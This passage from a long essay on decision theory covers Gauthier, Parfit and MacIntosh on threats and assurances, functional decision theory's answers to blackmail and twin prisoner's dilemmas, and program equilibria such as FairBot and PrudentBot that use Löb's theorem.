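If the threat fails and he carries it out, neither has a usable lane, which is the worst outcome for both. If he had never made the threat, he would have maintained the lane alone, which is his second-best outcome. Carrying out the threat leaves him worse off than if he had never made it, so it is irrational under the revised rule. He can foresee this, so he cannot sincerely make the threat.

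Gauthier noticed that when an assurance succeeds, the other person has already helped and the speaker must then act on it to his own disadvantage, whereas when a threat succeeds, the speaker does not have to carry it out.

The table applies the 1984 principles and the 1994 rule to the baron's tactics, at the point where he has to do something that costs him. (It assumes that each commitment was worth making when he made it. For the bomb it uses the payoff of −100 from Yudkowsky's version of the nuclear dilemma.)

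| Commitment | His payoff if he follows it | His payoff without any commitment | 1984 principles | 1994 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copying, after she cooperates** | 3 | 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **Blackmail, after she refuses** | −100 | 0 | Reveal | Stay silent |
| **Nuclear blackmail, after she refuses** | −100 | 1 | Set off the bomb | Do not set it off |

If the baron follows the 1994 rule and the countess knows it, she can ignore his threats and still cooperate with him in the prisoner's dilemma. The rule doesn't require a baseline for her, because he only has to compare his own payoffs.

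For the same reason, the rule does not protect her from every kind of extortion. In the plain dilemma, the baron can commit to defecting with probability 0.6 when she cooperates. If the random draw requires him to cooperate, he gets 3 instead of 5, but still more than the 1 he would have had without the commitment. The rule therefore lets him honour this tactic, even though it leaves her with barely more than she would get from mutual defection.

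The rule also does not help her against a baron who has bound himself by some other means. Suppose she intends never to pay, and he threatens her anyway. Refusing gives her −100, but if she had never formed the intention, she would have paid and lost only 10. She therefore drops the intention and pays. A baron who can predict this has no reason to be deterred by her intention.

### Cooperation with a risk

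MacIntosh tests the revised rule with a dilemma in which the other player moves first. He will make it 80% likely that he cooperates, provided you make it certain that you will cooperate when your turn comes. You cannot offer to cooperate only if he does, so you may have to cooperate knowing that he has defected.

With the usual payoffs, forming the intention gives you an expected payoff of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4, compared with 1 from mutual defection. But if he defects, following through gives you 0, whereas you would have had 1 if you had never formed the intention. By the 1994 rule, you should then defect. Because you know this beforehand, you cannot guarantee that you will cooperate, so he has no reason to cooperate either.

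Your offer has the structure of a threat as Gauthier defines it, even though it sounds like a promise. It is worth making because it will probably influence the other player, but carrying it out after an unlucky result leaves you worse off than if you had never made it. With these payoffs, the intention is worth forming whenever the other player's chance of cooperating is above one in three. The revised rule, however, permits it only if you are sure you will never face a defector.

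Gauthier found the problem himself. In his example, two people can help each other, but chance determines whether the exchange will benefit the one who helps second. If they help each other, the second helper gets 8 with a probability of 0.8 and 0 with a probability of 0.2, an average of 6.4. If neither helps, he gets 5, so it is worth giving an unconditional assurance that he will help. But if he is unlucky, he will do better to break it. The most he can sincerely offer is to help if chance is favourable. That offer is worth only 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the other person, who declines because he gets 9 without any exchange.

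Gauthier considered restoring his earlier theory to rescue the exchange. Under that theory, the agent asks only whether the commitment was a good bet when he made it. Gauthier rejected this because an agent whose threat has failed now knows that making it did not improve his life, and he would be ignoring that knowledge if he carried out the threat.

MacIntosh thinks this gets the risks backwards. In the deterrence paradox, the revised rule saves the leader from an unlikely disaster by exposing her to a much more likely one. With the figures above, refusing to form the intention lowers her expected utility from −10 to −90. Unlike someone who carries out a threat, someone who keeps an assurance can console herself that she is better off than if she had never given it. But MacIntosh doubts that this consolation is enough to distinguish the two cases, since in both the agent gives up something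 she could have had.

### Policies and apocalyptic threats

Gauthier could still justify some of these commitments by treating them as parts of a policy. Suppose a firm announces that it will match any price cut by a competitor. Carrying out the threat may lose money in one case. But if the policy has prevented many other price cuts, the firm may still be better off following it than if it had never adopted it. In that case, the revised rule requires the firm to match the cut.

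The same reasoning can justify the baron in carrying out his threat if he makes a business of blackmail. Each success brings him 10 and each failure costs him 100. If at least ten countesses have paid or will pay for each one who refuses, he can reveal the secret of the one who refuses and be no worse off than if he had never begun. A countess can defend a policy of refusal in the same way. If she would otherwise have paid every baron 10, and her policy deters at least nine other barons, one exposure costs her no more than paying would have.

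A policy also makes risky cooperation possible, much more easily than it does blackmail. In MacIntosh's dilemma, a person who cooperates with a defector loses 1 compared with mutual defection, while each success brings a gain of 2, so a single success more than makes up for a failure. MacIntosh's objection still applies to a person who expects to face the dilemma only once.

Gauthier excluded threats he called apocalyptic, where carrying out the threat would lose more than the whole policy could ever gain. In Armstrong's original version of the nuclear dilemma, the bomb has a payoff of minus infinity instead of −100, so no number of successful threats can justify setting it off. Gauthier concluded that his theory does not sharply separate assurances from threats after all. He suggested that a policy of making threats may be rational only against people who are not fully rational, since a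 rational person might adopt a policy of resisting threats.

### The reversion problem

Both of Gauthier's theories require an agent to act on an intention after it has had its effect on other people. MacIntosh argues that neither gives the agent a reason to do so. Suppose the second mover in the prisoner's dilemma intends to return cooperation, and the first mover has cooperated because of this. An intention to defect would now benefit the second mover more, bringing 5 instead of 3. If rational intentions are the ones that benefit the agent most, the second mover should switch to this intention and act on it. The first mover can foresee this and will not cooperate.

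The philosopher Mark Vorobej made the same objection about deterrence. Before an attack, an agent benefits from being disposed to retaliate, but once the attack has happened the agent would do better to be disposed not to. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem, because the agent reverts to choosing as a straightforward maximizer would.

Gauthier suggested in correspondence with MacIntosh that someone whose commitments reverted would not be deliberating in the most advantageous way, since others would know the commitments were empty. The revised rule is also meant to prevent reversion, by excluding actions the agent could not have intended when giving the assurance. MacIntosh agreed that a way of deliberating that prevented reversion would be better. But he argued that as long as an agent judges intentions by unchanged desires, those desires will favour dropping the restriction once the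 other player has acted.

### Changing one's aims

MacIntosh proposes changing the agent's desires. He keeps the standard principle that an action is rational if it best serves the desires the agent has when she acts. On his view, it is also rational for her to acquire different desires if having them would better serve her present ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, the second mover should come to care more about keeping this kind of promise than about the original payoffs. If keeping the promise is worth more than 2 to her, she prefers to cooperate and has no reason to return to her old desires.

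The leader in the deterrence paradox should replace her desire to minimize all harm with a desire to minimize harm except when she must inflict it to carry out a threat she made to prevent an attack. If the enemy attacks, she retaliates because she wants to. The new desire serves the old one by making an attack less likely, and retaliating serves the new desire.

MacIntosh compares this with arming a doomsday device that will retaliate automatically. He argues that if it would be rational to arm the device, it would also be rational to take a pill that changed one's desires to the same effect. He adds that a fully rational person would not need a pill, because her desires would respond to the advantages of changing them, just as her beliefs respond to evidence.

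MacIntosh also argues that the rival theories contradict themselves. If a leader can arrange to be brainwashed into intending to retaliate, her aim of reducing harm requires her to do so. But MacIntosh infers that if a theory forbids the intention, it also forbids any action that would produce it, so the same action is both required and forbidden. Parfit would reject that inference, because he thinks it can be rational to give oneself a disposition that it would be irrational to act on. On that view, the theory does not contradict itself.

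MacIntosh's remedy restores blackmail along with cooperation, because it gives a baron reason to acquire a taste for exposing people who refuse to pay him.

The countess has one defence, because MacIntosh's agent wants to carry out a threat only against someone it could have influenced. If the baron finds that she would have refused whatever he threatened, he loses his reason to expose her. But if his threat made her more likely to pay and she refused anyway, he still reveals the affair.

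### Whether a useful belief is true

Parfit finished *Bombs and Coconuts*, a reply to another essay by Gauthier, in 1994. By then Gauthier had replaced his first position with the view that it is rational to act on a disposition only if acquiring it has made one's life go better on the whole. This change was meant to deal with the coconut case, since the threat-ignorer now knows that his disposition will kill him and so can rationally hand over the coconut.

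In a further version of Parfit's story, the man would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer, so acquiring the disposition has made his life go better even if it kills him today. A rescue party has just landed on the beach, so if he gives in once, he will soon be free. On Gauthier's view he should still refuse to hand over the coconut. Gauthier's treatment of policies in *Assure and Threaten* seems to have the same result, since even if the man dies now, he is better off than if he had never adopted the policy.

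Gauthier could avoid this by saying that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it is still advantageous. The man would then hand over the coconut. But this change would also undermine promises. Being trustworthy is useful while people are negotiating an agreement. Once the other person has done her part, someone who can break his promise secretly would do better to stop being trustworthy, at least for long enough to break it. Like MacIntosh's reversion problem, this leaves the second mover free to defect.

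Parfit also rejected the argument that led Gauthier to his theory. Gauthier claimed that people do better if they believe it rational to act on advantageous dispositions. Parfit replied that even if this is so, a belief can be useful and false. If a demon rewarded everyone who believed that rational acts require being called Bertie and wearing a pink bow tie, people would benefit from believing this, but that would not make it true.

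The philosopher Shelly Kagan raised a related difficulty for an early version of the argument, in which Gauthier used the standard theory to show that people should replace it with his own. The two theories are incompatible, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the standard theory is false, an argument that relies on it gives no support to Gauthier's theory.

For each position, the table shows what a player should do in a single encounter and what someone who holds it has to give up.

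| Position | After the other player cooperates | After a threat fails | What its defender gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard theory, defended by Parfit** | Defect | Do not carry it out | The claim that people who always act rationally do best |
| **Gauthier, 1984 and 1986** | Cooperate | Carry it out | The claim that it is irrational to harm oneself for nothing |
| **Gauthier, 1994** | Cooperate | Do not carry it out | Deterrence, and cooperation that might end in a loss |
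| **MacIntosh** | Cooperate, from a new desire | Carry it out, from a new desire | The claim that a rational person can keep the same aims throughout |

Parfit thought the drawback of his own view was acceptable. He pointed out that the standard theory also recommends becoming trustworthy if that is best for us, and differs from Gauthier's only in implying that it is irrational to keep a promise when doing so is worse for us. But he conceded that people may find it hard to become disposed to do what they believe to be irrational, and may need drugs or hypnosis to do so. If they have no such means and cannot hide their intentions, they will fail to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, and a baron in the same position will be unable to blackmail anyone.

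## Functional decision theory: refuse the blackmailer, cooperate with the twin

Gauthier, Parfit and MacIntosh argued about whether a useful intention makes it rational to do what one intended. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a theory that does without intentions. An agent who follows it chooses the output of her decision procedure, and takes into account everything that depends on this output, including other people's predictions of her. By this reasoning she refuses a blackmailer who can predict her and cooperates with a twin who thinks as she does. (Yudkowsky and Soares list Gauthier's 1994 article among the theory's forerunners.)

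### Three ways to evaluate an action

Under causal, evidential and functional decision theory, an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility. She calculates an action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by the probability that it would follow if she took the action, and adding up the results. The theories differ in how she should work out these probabilities.

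- An evidential agent asks what she would expect if she learned that she had taken the action.
- A causal agent asks what the action would bring about. She imagines changing the action and its effects, and holds everything else fixed.
- A functional agent asks what would follow if her decision procedure gave this output wherever anyone runs it or predicts it.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose the opaque box holds $1,000,000 or nothing, the transparent box holds $1,000, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. An evidential agent expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 from taking only the opaque box and $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000 from taking both, so she takes one. A causal agent reasons that the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, so she will get $1,000 more by taking both. A functional agent calculates the same figures as the evidential agent, but for a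 different reason. The predictor relied on a model of her decision procedure, so when she imagines the procedure producing a different output, she imagines a different prediction too.

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, uses an imaginary gene to distinguish evidential from functional agents. The gene makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. An evidential agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the gene. Causal and functional agents smoke because whether they have the gene does not depend on what they do or on anyone's prediction of it.

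Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and her predictor to two working calculators. If both add 6288 and 1048, both show 7336, and it makes no sense to imagine one showing a different sum while the other still shows 7336. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. Two calculators can also both be pink without the colour of one depending on the colour of the other.

### The letter and the twin

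Yudkowsky and Soares take their main blackmail problem, mechanical blackmail, from an earlier paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that, once started, sends the victim a letter and then publishes the information unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running, so the victim has no reason to doubt the threat. Because publication would hurt the blackmailer too, she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and her predictions are always correct.

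Causal and evidential agents both pay, because once they have the letter, they see a choice between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can work this out, so she sends them letters. Both kinds of agent would have paid beforehand for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

A functional agent asks what would follow if her procedure's reply to a blackmail letter were "pay", and what would follow if it were "refuse". The reply determines both what she does if she gets a letter and what the blackmailer predicts she will do. In the prisoner's dilemma against a twin, the two players sit in separate rooms and reason in exactly the same way, so the procedure's output determines both players' choices.

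| Problem | Output of her procedure | What else depends on the output | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mechanical blackmail** | Pay | The blackmailer predicts payment and sends the letter | −$1,000 |
| **Mechanical blackmail** | Refuse | The blackmailer predicts refusal and sends nothing | $0 |
| **Twin prisoner's dilemma** | Cooperate | The twin cooperates | 3 |
| **Twin prisoner's dilemma** | Defect | The twin defects | 1 |

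An agent who follows functional decision theory refuses the blackmailer and cooperates with her twin. A causal agent defects against her twin, because her choice has no causal effect on the twin's and she gains by defecting whatever the twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets a payoff of 1.

In Armstrong's model the baron held the superior epistemic vantage, because he chose a tactic and the countess took it as fixed. In mechanical blackmail the victim holds it. The blackmailer treats the victim's reply as a fact to discover, and then does whatever is best for herself given that fact. Functional decision theory enables the victim to use this position, but she has it only because the blackmailer predicts before she threatens. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* makes a related point, that a decision problem shades into a game when a predictor acts on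 what someone would do in a situation that may never arise. (A threatener who commits himself without predicting anything poses a different problem.)

### Refusal requires more than cooperation

An agent could cooperate with her twin and still pay the blackmailer. To cooperate, she only has to let the twin's choice vary with her own, but to refuse the blackmailer, she also has to let the letter's arrival vary, even though she is holding the letter. If she treated the letter as a settled fact, she would compare −$1,000 with −$1,000,000 and pay, even if she carefully tracked everything else that depended on her output.

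An agent can cooperate with the twin without refusing the blackmailer. Evidential agents cooperate with the twin because their own cooperation is evidence that the twin cooperates, but they pay the blackmailer because they already know that the letter has come.

A functional agent instead uses the letter to identify which of her outputs is in question, namely her reply to a letter, and then evaluates that reply as if the blackmailer had not yet decided whether to write. In the version of the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, she chooses a policy, which gives an action for everything she might observe. They think this changes the results only in some problems with several agents.

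The same treatment of evidence makes her keep promises. In a problem that Parfit devised, a traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the payment but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000. Once she is safely in the city, a causal or evidential agent would keep the money, so the driver usually leaves such agents behind. A functional agent works out what each output would bring her on average:

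- if she would pay, −0.99 × $1,000 − 0.01 × $1,000,000 = −$10,990;
- if she would not pay, −0.99 × $1,000,000 = −$990,000.

She therefore pays the driver $1,000 but refuses the same sum to the blackmailer, because a driver who predicts that she will pay rescues her, while a blackmailer who predicts it threatens her. She does not need to classify either proposal as an offer or a threat, or compare it with a moral baseline. But she does need to know what the driver and the blackmailer would have done if they had predicted a different reply. Nesov had looked for a formal way to determine what would have happened otherwise, but in these problems that information is part of the description.

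### When refusal stops paying

Suppose the blackmailer sometimes mistakes a refuser for someone who will pay, with probability *e*, but never misses a real payer. An agent who pays always gets a letter and loses $1,000. An agent who refuses gets a letter with probability *e* and loses $1,000,000 × *e* on average. Refusing is better only if *e* is below 0.1%. At an error rate of 0.09%, the example Yudkowsky and Soares use, it costs $900 on average, so a functional agent refuses even when she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her. (They add that she pays if the rate is 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110. They presumably meant 0.11%.)

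More generally, let *d* be the demand and *D* the damage. Let *r* be the probability that a refuser receives a threat, and *s* the probability that a payer does. Refusing is better if *rD* < *sd*, or

*r*/*s* < *d*/*D*.

The agent can refuse safely only if refusing makes a threat much less likely, or if the demand is large relative to the threatened damage.

If a fraction *m* of blackmailers threaten everyone without predicting and the rest predict perfectly, refusing is the better policy only if *m* is below *d*/*D*, the same limit as for the barons who had always enjoyed scandal. If the remaining blackmailers make mistakes at rate *e*, a refuser receives a threat with probability *m* + (1 − *m*)*e*.

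This assumes that she cannot tell the two sorts of blackmailer apart. If she knew that a letter came from someone who threatens everybody, its arrival would not depend on her output, and a functional agent would pay.

If few people refuse, a blackmailer can profit even when her predictions are too inaccurate for refusing to be the better policy. She gains $1,000 from each payment and loses $1,000,000 from each refusal. If one person in a hundred refuses, the other 99 bring her $99,000, so she makes a profit as long as she misjudges the refuser less than 9.9% of the time. Refusing is the better policy only at a far lower error rate, so a functional agent would pay a blackmailer whose error rate was close to 9.9%. If half or more of all people refuse, she makes a profit only with an error rate below 0.1%, which is low enough that her victims do better to refuse.

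### How similar the twin must be

Cooperation also depends on accuracy. Suppose the twin makes the same choice as the agent with probability *a*. With the standard payoffs, cooperating brings the agent 3*a* on average, and defecting brings *a* + 5(1 − *a*) = 5 − 4*a*. Cooperating is better if

3*a* > 5 − 4*a*,

so *a* must be above 5/7, or about 71%. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, mutual cooperation brings each player $1,000,000, mutual defection brings $1,000, and a lone defector gets $1,001,000 while the cooperator gets nothing. Defection then adds so little that the twin has to match the agent only 50.05% of the time.

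To compare the two problems, suppose the baron also predicts the countess correctly with probability *a*, whichever reply she would give. She then receives a threat with probability *a* if she would pay and 1 − *a* if she would refuse. If the threatened damage is 100, she does better by paying any demand below 100(1 − *a*)/*a*.

| Accuracy of the baron or twin | Demand up to which she pays | Payoff from cooperating with the twin | Payoff from defecting |
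|---|---|---|---|
| **70%** | 42.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| **80%** | 25 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| **90%** | 11.1 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| **99%** | 1.0 | 2.97 | 1.04 |
| **100%** | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Armstrong's baron demands 10, so a functional agent refuses him only if his accuracy is above 10/11, or about 91%. Between 71% and 91%, she cooperates with her twin but pays the baron. If he demanded more, she would refuse at a lower accuracy. For a demand of 60, the threshold would be 62.5%, an accuracy too low for her to cooperate with a twin.

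The baron can extract more from her if his predictions are less accurate. He can get about 1 at 99% accuracy and 25 at 80%. If he threatened everyone without predicting their responses, he could demand almost 100.

These figures assume that the players' choices match only because one depends on the other. If a shared gene inclined two players to the same choice 90% of the time, and neither had modelled the other's reasoning, an evidential agent would cooperate, but a functional agent would treat the match like the colour of the calculators and defect.

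Real cases may fall in between. Suppose the other player runs the agent's procedure with probability *k*, and otherwise makes up his own mind and cooperates with probability *c*. Her expected payoff is 3*k* + 3*c*(1 − *k*) if she cooperates and *k* + (1 + 4*c*)(1 − *k*) if she defects. Cooperating is better if

*k* > (1 + *c*)/(3 + *c*).

The threshold is one third if an independent player would always defect, and one half if he would always cooperate. It is higher in the second case because she gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector.

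No one has given a general method for finding *k*. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020), Levinstein and Soares presented functional decision theory and acknowledged that a complete version needs a way to measure how similar two algorithms are and an account of what would be true if a procedure gave a different output from its actual one. A fixed procedure gives its output by logical necessity, so an agent considering a different output has to reason from an impossible assumption.

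Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical problem and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false. Schwarz objected that when mathematicians assume something impossible, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if the agent's procedure in fact outputs "refuse", supposing that it outputs "pay" would imply both that the blackmailer sends a letter and that she does not.

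Schwarz also thinks that a functional agent considers too many dependencies. In his example, a man knows that having a child would make his life miserable, but has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant having no child, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. He therefore has the child, while a causal agent would stay childless and live better.

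### A letter without a threat

A problem called XOR blackmail has a misleading name, because nobody in it threatens anyone. An agent has heard a rumour that termites have infested her house, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true:

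- she has no termites and would pay;
- she has termites and would not pay.

The letter explains this rule, and she receives it.

An evidential agent pays because, once the letter has come, paying would prove that her house is sound and refusing would prove that it is infested. But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. If the probability of an infestation is *p*, a person who would pay loses $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 × (1 − *p*) on average, because she gets the letter whenever the house is sound. A person who would refuse loses only $1,000,000 × *p* on average.

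Causal and functional agents both refuse to pay. A causal agent sees that paying would not remove any termites. A functional agent sees that her output determines under what conditions she gets a letter, but does not affect whether the house has termites. If it does have termites, she believes the letter would never have come had she been going to pay. A causal agent believes she would still have received the letter and paid for nothing, which means that the predictor would have made a mistake.

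In the termite problem, refusing is better however accurate the predictor is, because a payer loses $1,000 whenever she gets a letter and nothing she does affects the house. In mechanical blackmail, the sender will harm a victim who refuses, so refusing is better only if it usually prevents the threat. A causal agent is therefore safe from the termite letter but has no defence against a real threat.

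| Agent | Mechanical blackmail | XOR blackmail | Twin | Driver in the desert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | Pays | Refuses | Defects | Does not pay |
| **Evidential** | Pays | Pays | Cooperates | Does not pay |
| **Functional** | Refuses | Refuses | Cooperates | Pays |

The table assumes perfect prediction in both blackmail problems, an exact twin, and a driver who is right 99% of the time.

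### Once the letter has arrived

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, and in 2018 he published his objections. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse on the grounds that people who refuse seldom receive threats. This person has already received one, so "not being blackmailed isn't on the table". To rule out other reasons for refusing, he specifies that the victim will never be in such a situation again. He also makes the blackmailer extremely reliable but not infallible, so that a refuser can receive the threat.

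If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a functional agent also pays the $1 unless the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. The theory therefore tells people to pay an ordinary blackmailer, who makes mistakes more often than that. If the blackmailer is accurate enough, it tells them to refuse, even though the rare person threatened by mistake will then be ruined.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend refusing to pay because refusers lose less on average. At their error rate of 0.09%, 10,000 refusers receive an average of nine letters and lose $9 million in total, while 10,000 payers lose $10 million. They add that if committing in advance to refuse is rational, then acting as though one had committed should be rational too, and it avoids the trouble and expense of a real commitment.

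Schwarz accepts that selfish functional agents often do better on average across a population, but he would judge the theories by how well their agents do in each decision problem, however they came to face it. By that test the causal agent does better, because among people already holding the letter, those who pay lose less. He admits he cannot prove that his test is the right one, and that neither side can refute the other from neutral premises. The disagreement resembles Parfit's with Gauthier, since Schwarz can agree that people benefit from being disposed to refuse and still deny that refusing is rational.

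Some defenders deny that the losing case matters. A commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* dismissed it as a comparison of theories in worlds with zero probability. That objection holds if the blackmailer is infallible and so never sends a refuser a letter, but Schwarz's blackmailer makes mistakes.

Another reply is that a person who reads the letter should not assume she is the real victim. She may be a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's mind, whose answer decides whether the real victim gets a letter. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and had seen no argument that the point was relevant to rational choice.

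The reply is also weaker than it looks, because it persuades a causal reasoner to refuse only if she already expects to refuse. Suppose the blackmailer predicts by running one exact simulation of the victim, who cannot tell whether she is real or simulated and cares only about the real victim's money. If she expects to pay, she thinks she is equally likely to be either. Refusing would then prevent the letter if she is the simulation but cost $1,000,000 if she is real, an average loss of $500,000, so she pays. If she expects to refuse, she concludes that the blackmailer will almost never send a real letter, so she is almost certainly the simulation, and she refuses.

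Schwarz suggests getting both results another way, by giving a causal agent different preferences. If each twin cares about the other's payoff as much as her own, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to each, a lone defection 5 and mutual defection 2, so cooperation is the dominant action. A victim with enough pride would rather suffer exposure than submit, so a blackmailer who knows this leaves her alone.

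These preferences can work against each other. With Armstrong's payoffs, a selfish countess refuses if her pride makes refusal worth more than 90 to her. If she also cares about the baron as much as about herself, paying leaves their combined payoff unchanged, while refusing lowers it by 200. Her pride must then be worth more than 200 for her to refuse, so the concern for others that makes her cooperate also makes her easier to blackmail. Unlike a functional agent, she would cooperate even with a player she knew was going to defect, because a total of 5 is better than 2.

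### Judging commitments instead of acts

Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, online by July 2026, tries to end the dispute by recasting it as a question about commitment. Both sides accept that if a person could bind herself beforehand to refuse a blackmailer who predicts her, she should do it. Schmied suggests that she commit as soon as possible to always doing whatever it would have been good to have committed herself to. On this view, decision theory studies which choices are rational, while commitment theory studies how people should force their future selves to be irrational. A person who has made the commitment refuses the blackmailer and pays the driver, without needing to believe that either choice is rational at the time.

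Schmied tests the proposal on an adapted version of a problem by the philosopher Will MacAskill. A person must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the right box will cover her home in glitter that takes hours to clean up. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. A predictor put the bomb there because he expected her to take the right box if she saw the bomb. Otherwise he would have left the left box empty. He makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases.

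An agent who follows functional decision theory takes the bomb. Schmied's committed person also takes it, in despair, out of loyalty to her past self, who preferred a tiny risk of death to the certainty of hours of cleaning. Schmied thinks this makes the choice easier to understand, but leaves open whether anyone could go through with it.

In the discussion of *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* on Less Wrong, Wei Dai objected to giving up the word "rational". Dai, whose decision theory Yudkowsky and Soares also list as a forerunner, would rather look for an account of rationality on which people should always do what is rational. Schmied replied that the proposal was meant to help the two sides talk to each other. Schmied does not hold the view, and thinks functional decision theory and its relatives are closer to the truth.

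The proposal also leaves a gap when the prediction comes before the commitment. Suppose a blackmailer studied the victim last year, and she makes her general commitment today. If she reasons causally, nothing she does now can change last year's prediction, so a commitment to refuse this blackmailer could only hurt her. She therefore has reason to make an exception for him, which a functional agent would not do. Schmied thinks the gap hardly matters for humans, because nobody has yet modelled them closely enough.

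It matters more for the prisoner's dilemma. In the same discussion, Schmied agreed with a commenter that cooperating with a twin does not require commitment, only the right view of what depends on one's choice. Commitment does not supply that view. A causal agent who commits today will refuse a blackmailer who studies her tomorrow, but she will still defect against a twin copied from her yesterday.

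## Programs that read each other's code

The baron has the superior epistemic vantage in Armstrong's model, and the victim does in mechanical blackmail. Game theorists have also studied a setting that does not assume that either player has it. In this setting, the baron and the countess each write a program and submit it without seeing the other's. Each program then receives the other's source code and outputs an action.

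### Cooperating with a copy

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player chooses a program instead of an action, so no player could do better by switching programs while the others keep theirs.

The prisoner's dilemma has a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate and get 3. Each submits a program that compares its own text with the opponent's, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. If the countess submitted any other program, the baron's program would defect and she would get at most 1.

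A player can make its commitment conditional on the text of the other player's program, even though both move at once. But if each program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, a single extra space in one of them makes both defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine two charitable funds run by programs, each with $10,000 to give away. Each fund values a dollar either fund spends on global warming at 2 units, and a dollar spent on cleaning up its own town at 3. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000 units, and if both clean up their towns, each gets 30,000. If only one gives to the climate, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000. These are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. The two programs may have to differ, because each may contain code specific to its own town.

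### FairBot and Löb's theorem

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. Its program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. FairBot searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Statements about programs and proofs can be coded as statements about numbers, so Peano arithmetic can express them too. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

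It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the matter. Write □A for the statement "Peano arithmetic proves A". Löb's theorem is:

If Peano arithmetic proves □A → A, then it proves A.

The statement □A → A means that if Peano arithmetic proves A, then A is true. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove this statement only when it can already prove A itself. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that Gödel's result about consistency is a special case. If A is a contradiction, □A → A means that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so if Peano arithmetic proved its own consistency, it would also prove the contradiction.

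Now let A be "the baron's FairBot cooperates" and B be "the countess's FairBot cooperates".

1. If A has a proof, the countess's program will find it and cooperate. Peano arithmetic can verify this from her code, so it proves □A → B.
2. In the same way, it proves □B → A.
3. Together these give (□A and □B) → (A and B).
4. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can derive a proof of each part, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
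5. Steps 3 and 4 give □(A and B) → (A and B).
6. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".

Since a proof exists, each program finds it, and both cooperate. The argument depends only on what the programs do, so it also works for FairBots written in different programming languages.

FairBots cooperate because they require a proof before cooperating but not before defecting. Suppose two programs instead defect if they can prove that the opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperate. The same argument, with the two actions swapped, shows that both defect.

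Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, examined what happens when this kind of trusting program meets a FairBot with the same limit on proof length. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and any proof into another of the same length. The two programs' searches for a proof therefore both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate with a defector, which is impossible. So both fail, and FairBot defects while the trusting program cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues checked this proof by computer, settling a question open since 2022.

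A practical FairBot needs a limit of this kind, or it might search forever. Two FairBots with such a limit still cooperate if it is high enough, but Levine lists as an open problem how high it must be.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take the 5. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove two things:

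- the opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot;
- the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

A program that always cooperates fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and another PrudentBot each pass both tests, and Löb's theorem again leads to mutual cooperation.

For its second test, PrudentBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs the extra axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate, and showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything.

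Barasz and colleagues defend taking advantage of unconditional cooperators, using the example of a person who has a cold. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, whatever the host does. The host is in effect playing a prisoner's dilemma against an unconditional cooperator, and few people would cooperate in return by infecting their friends.

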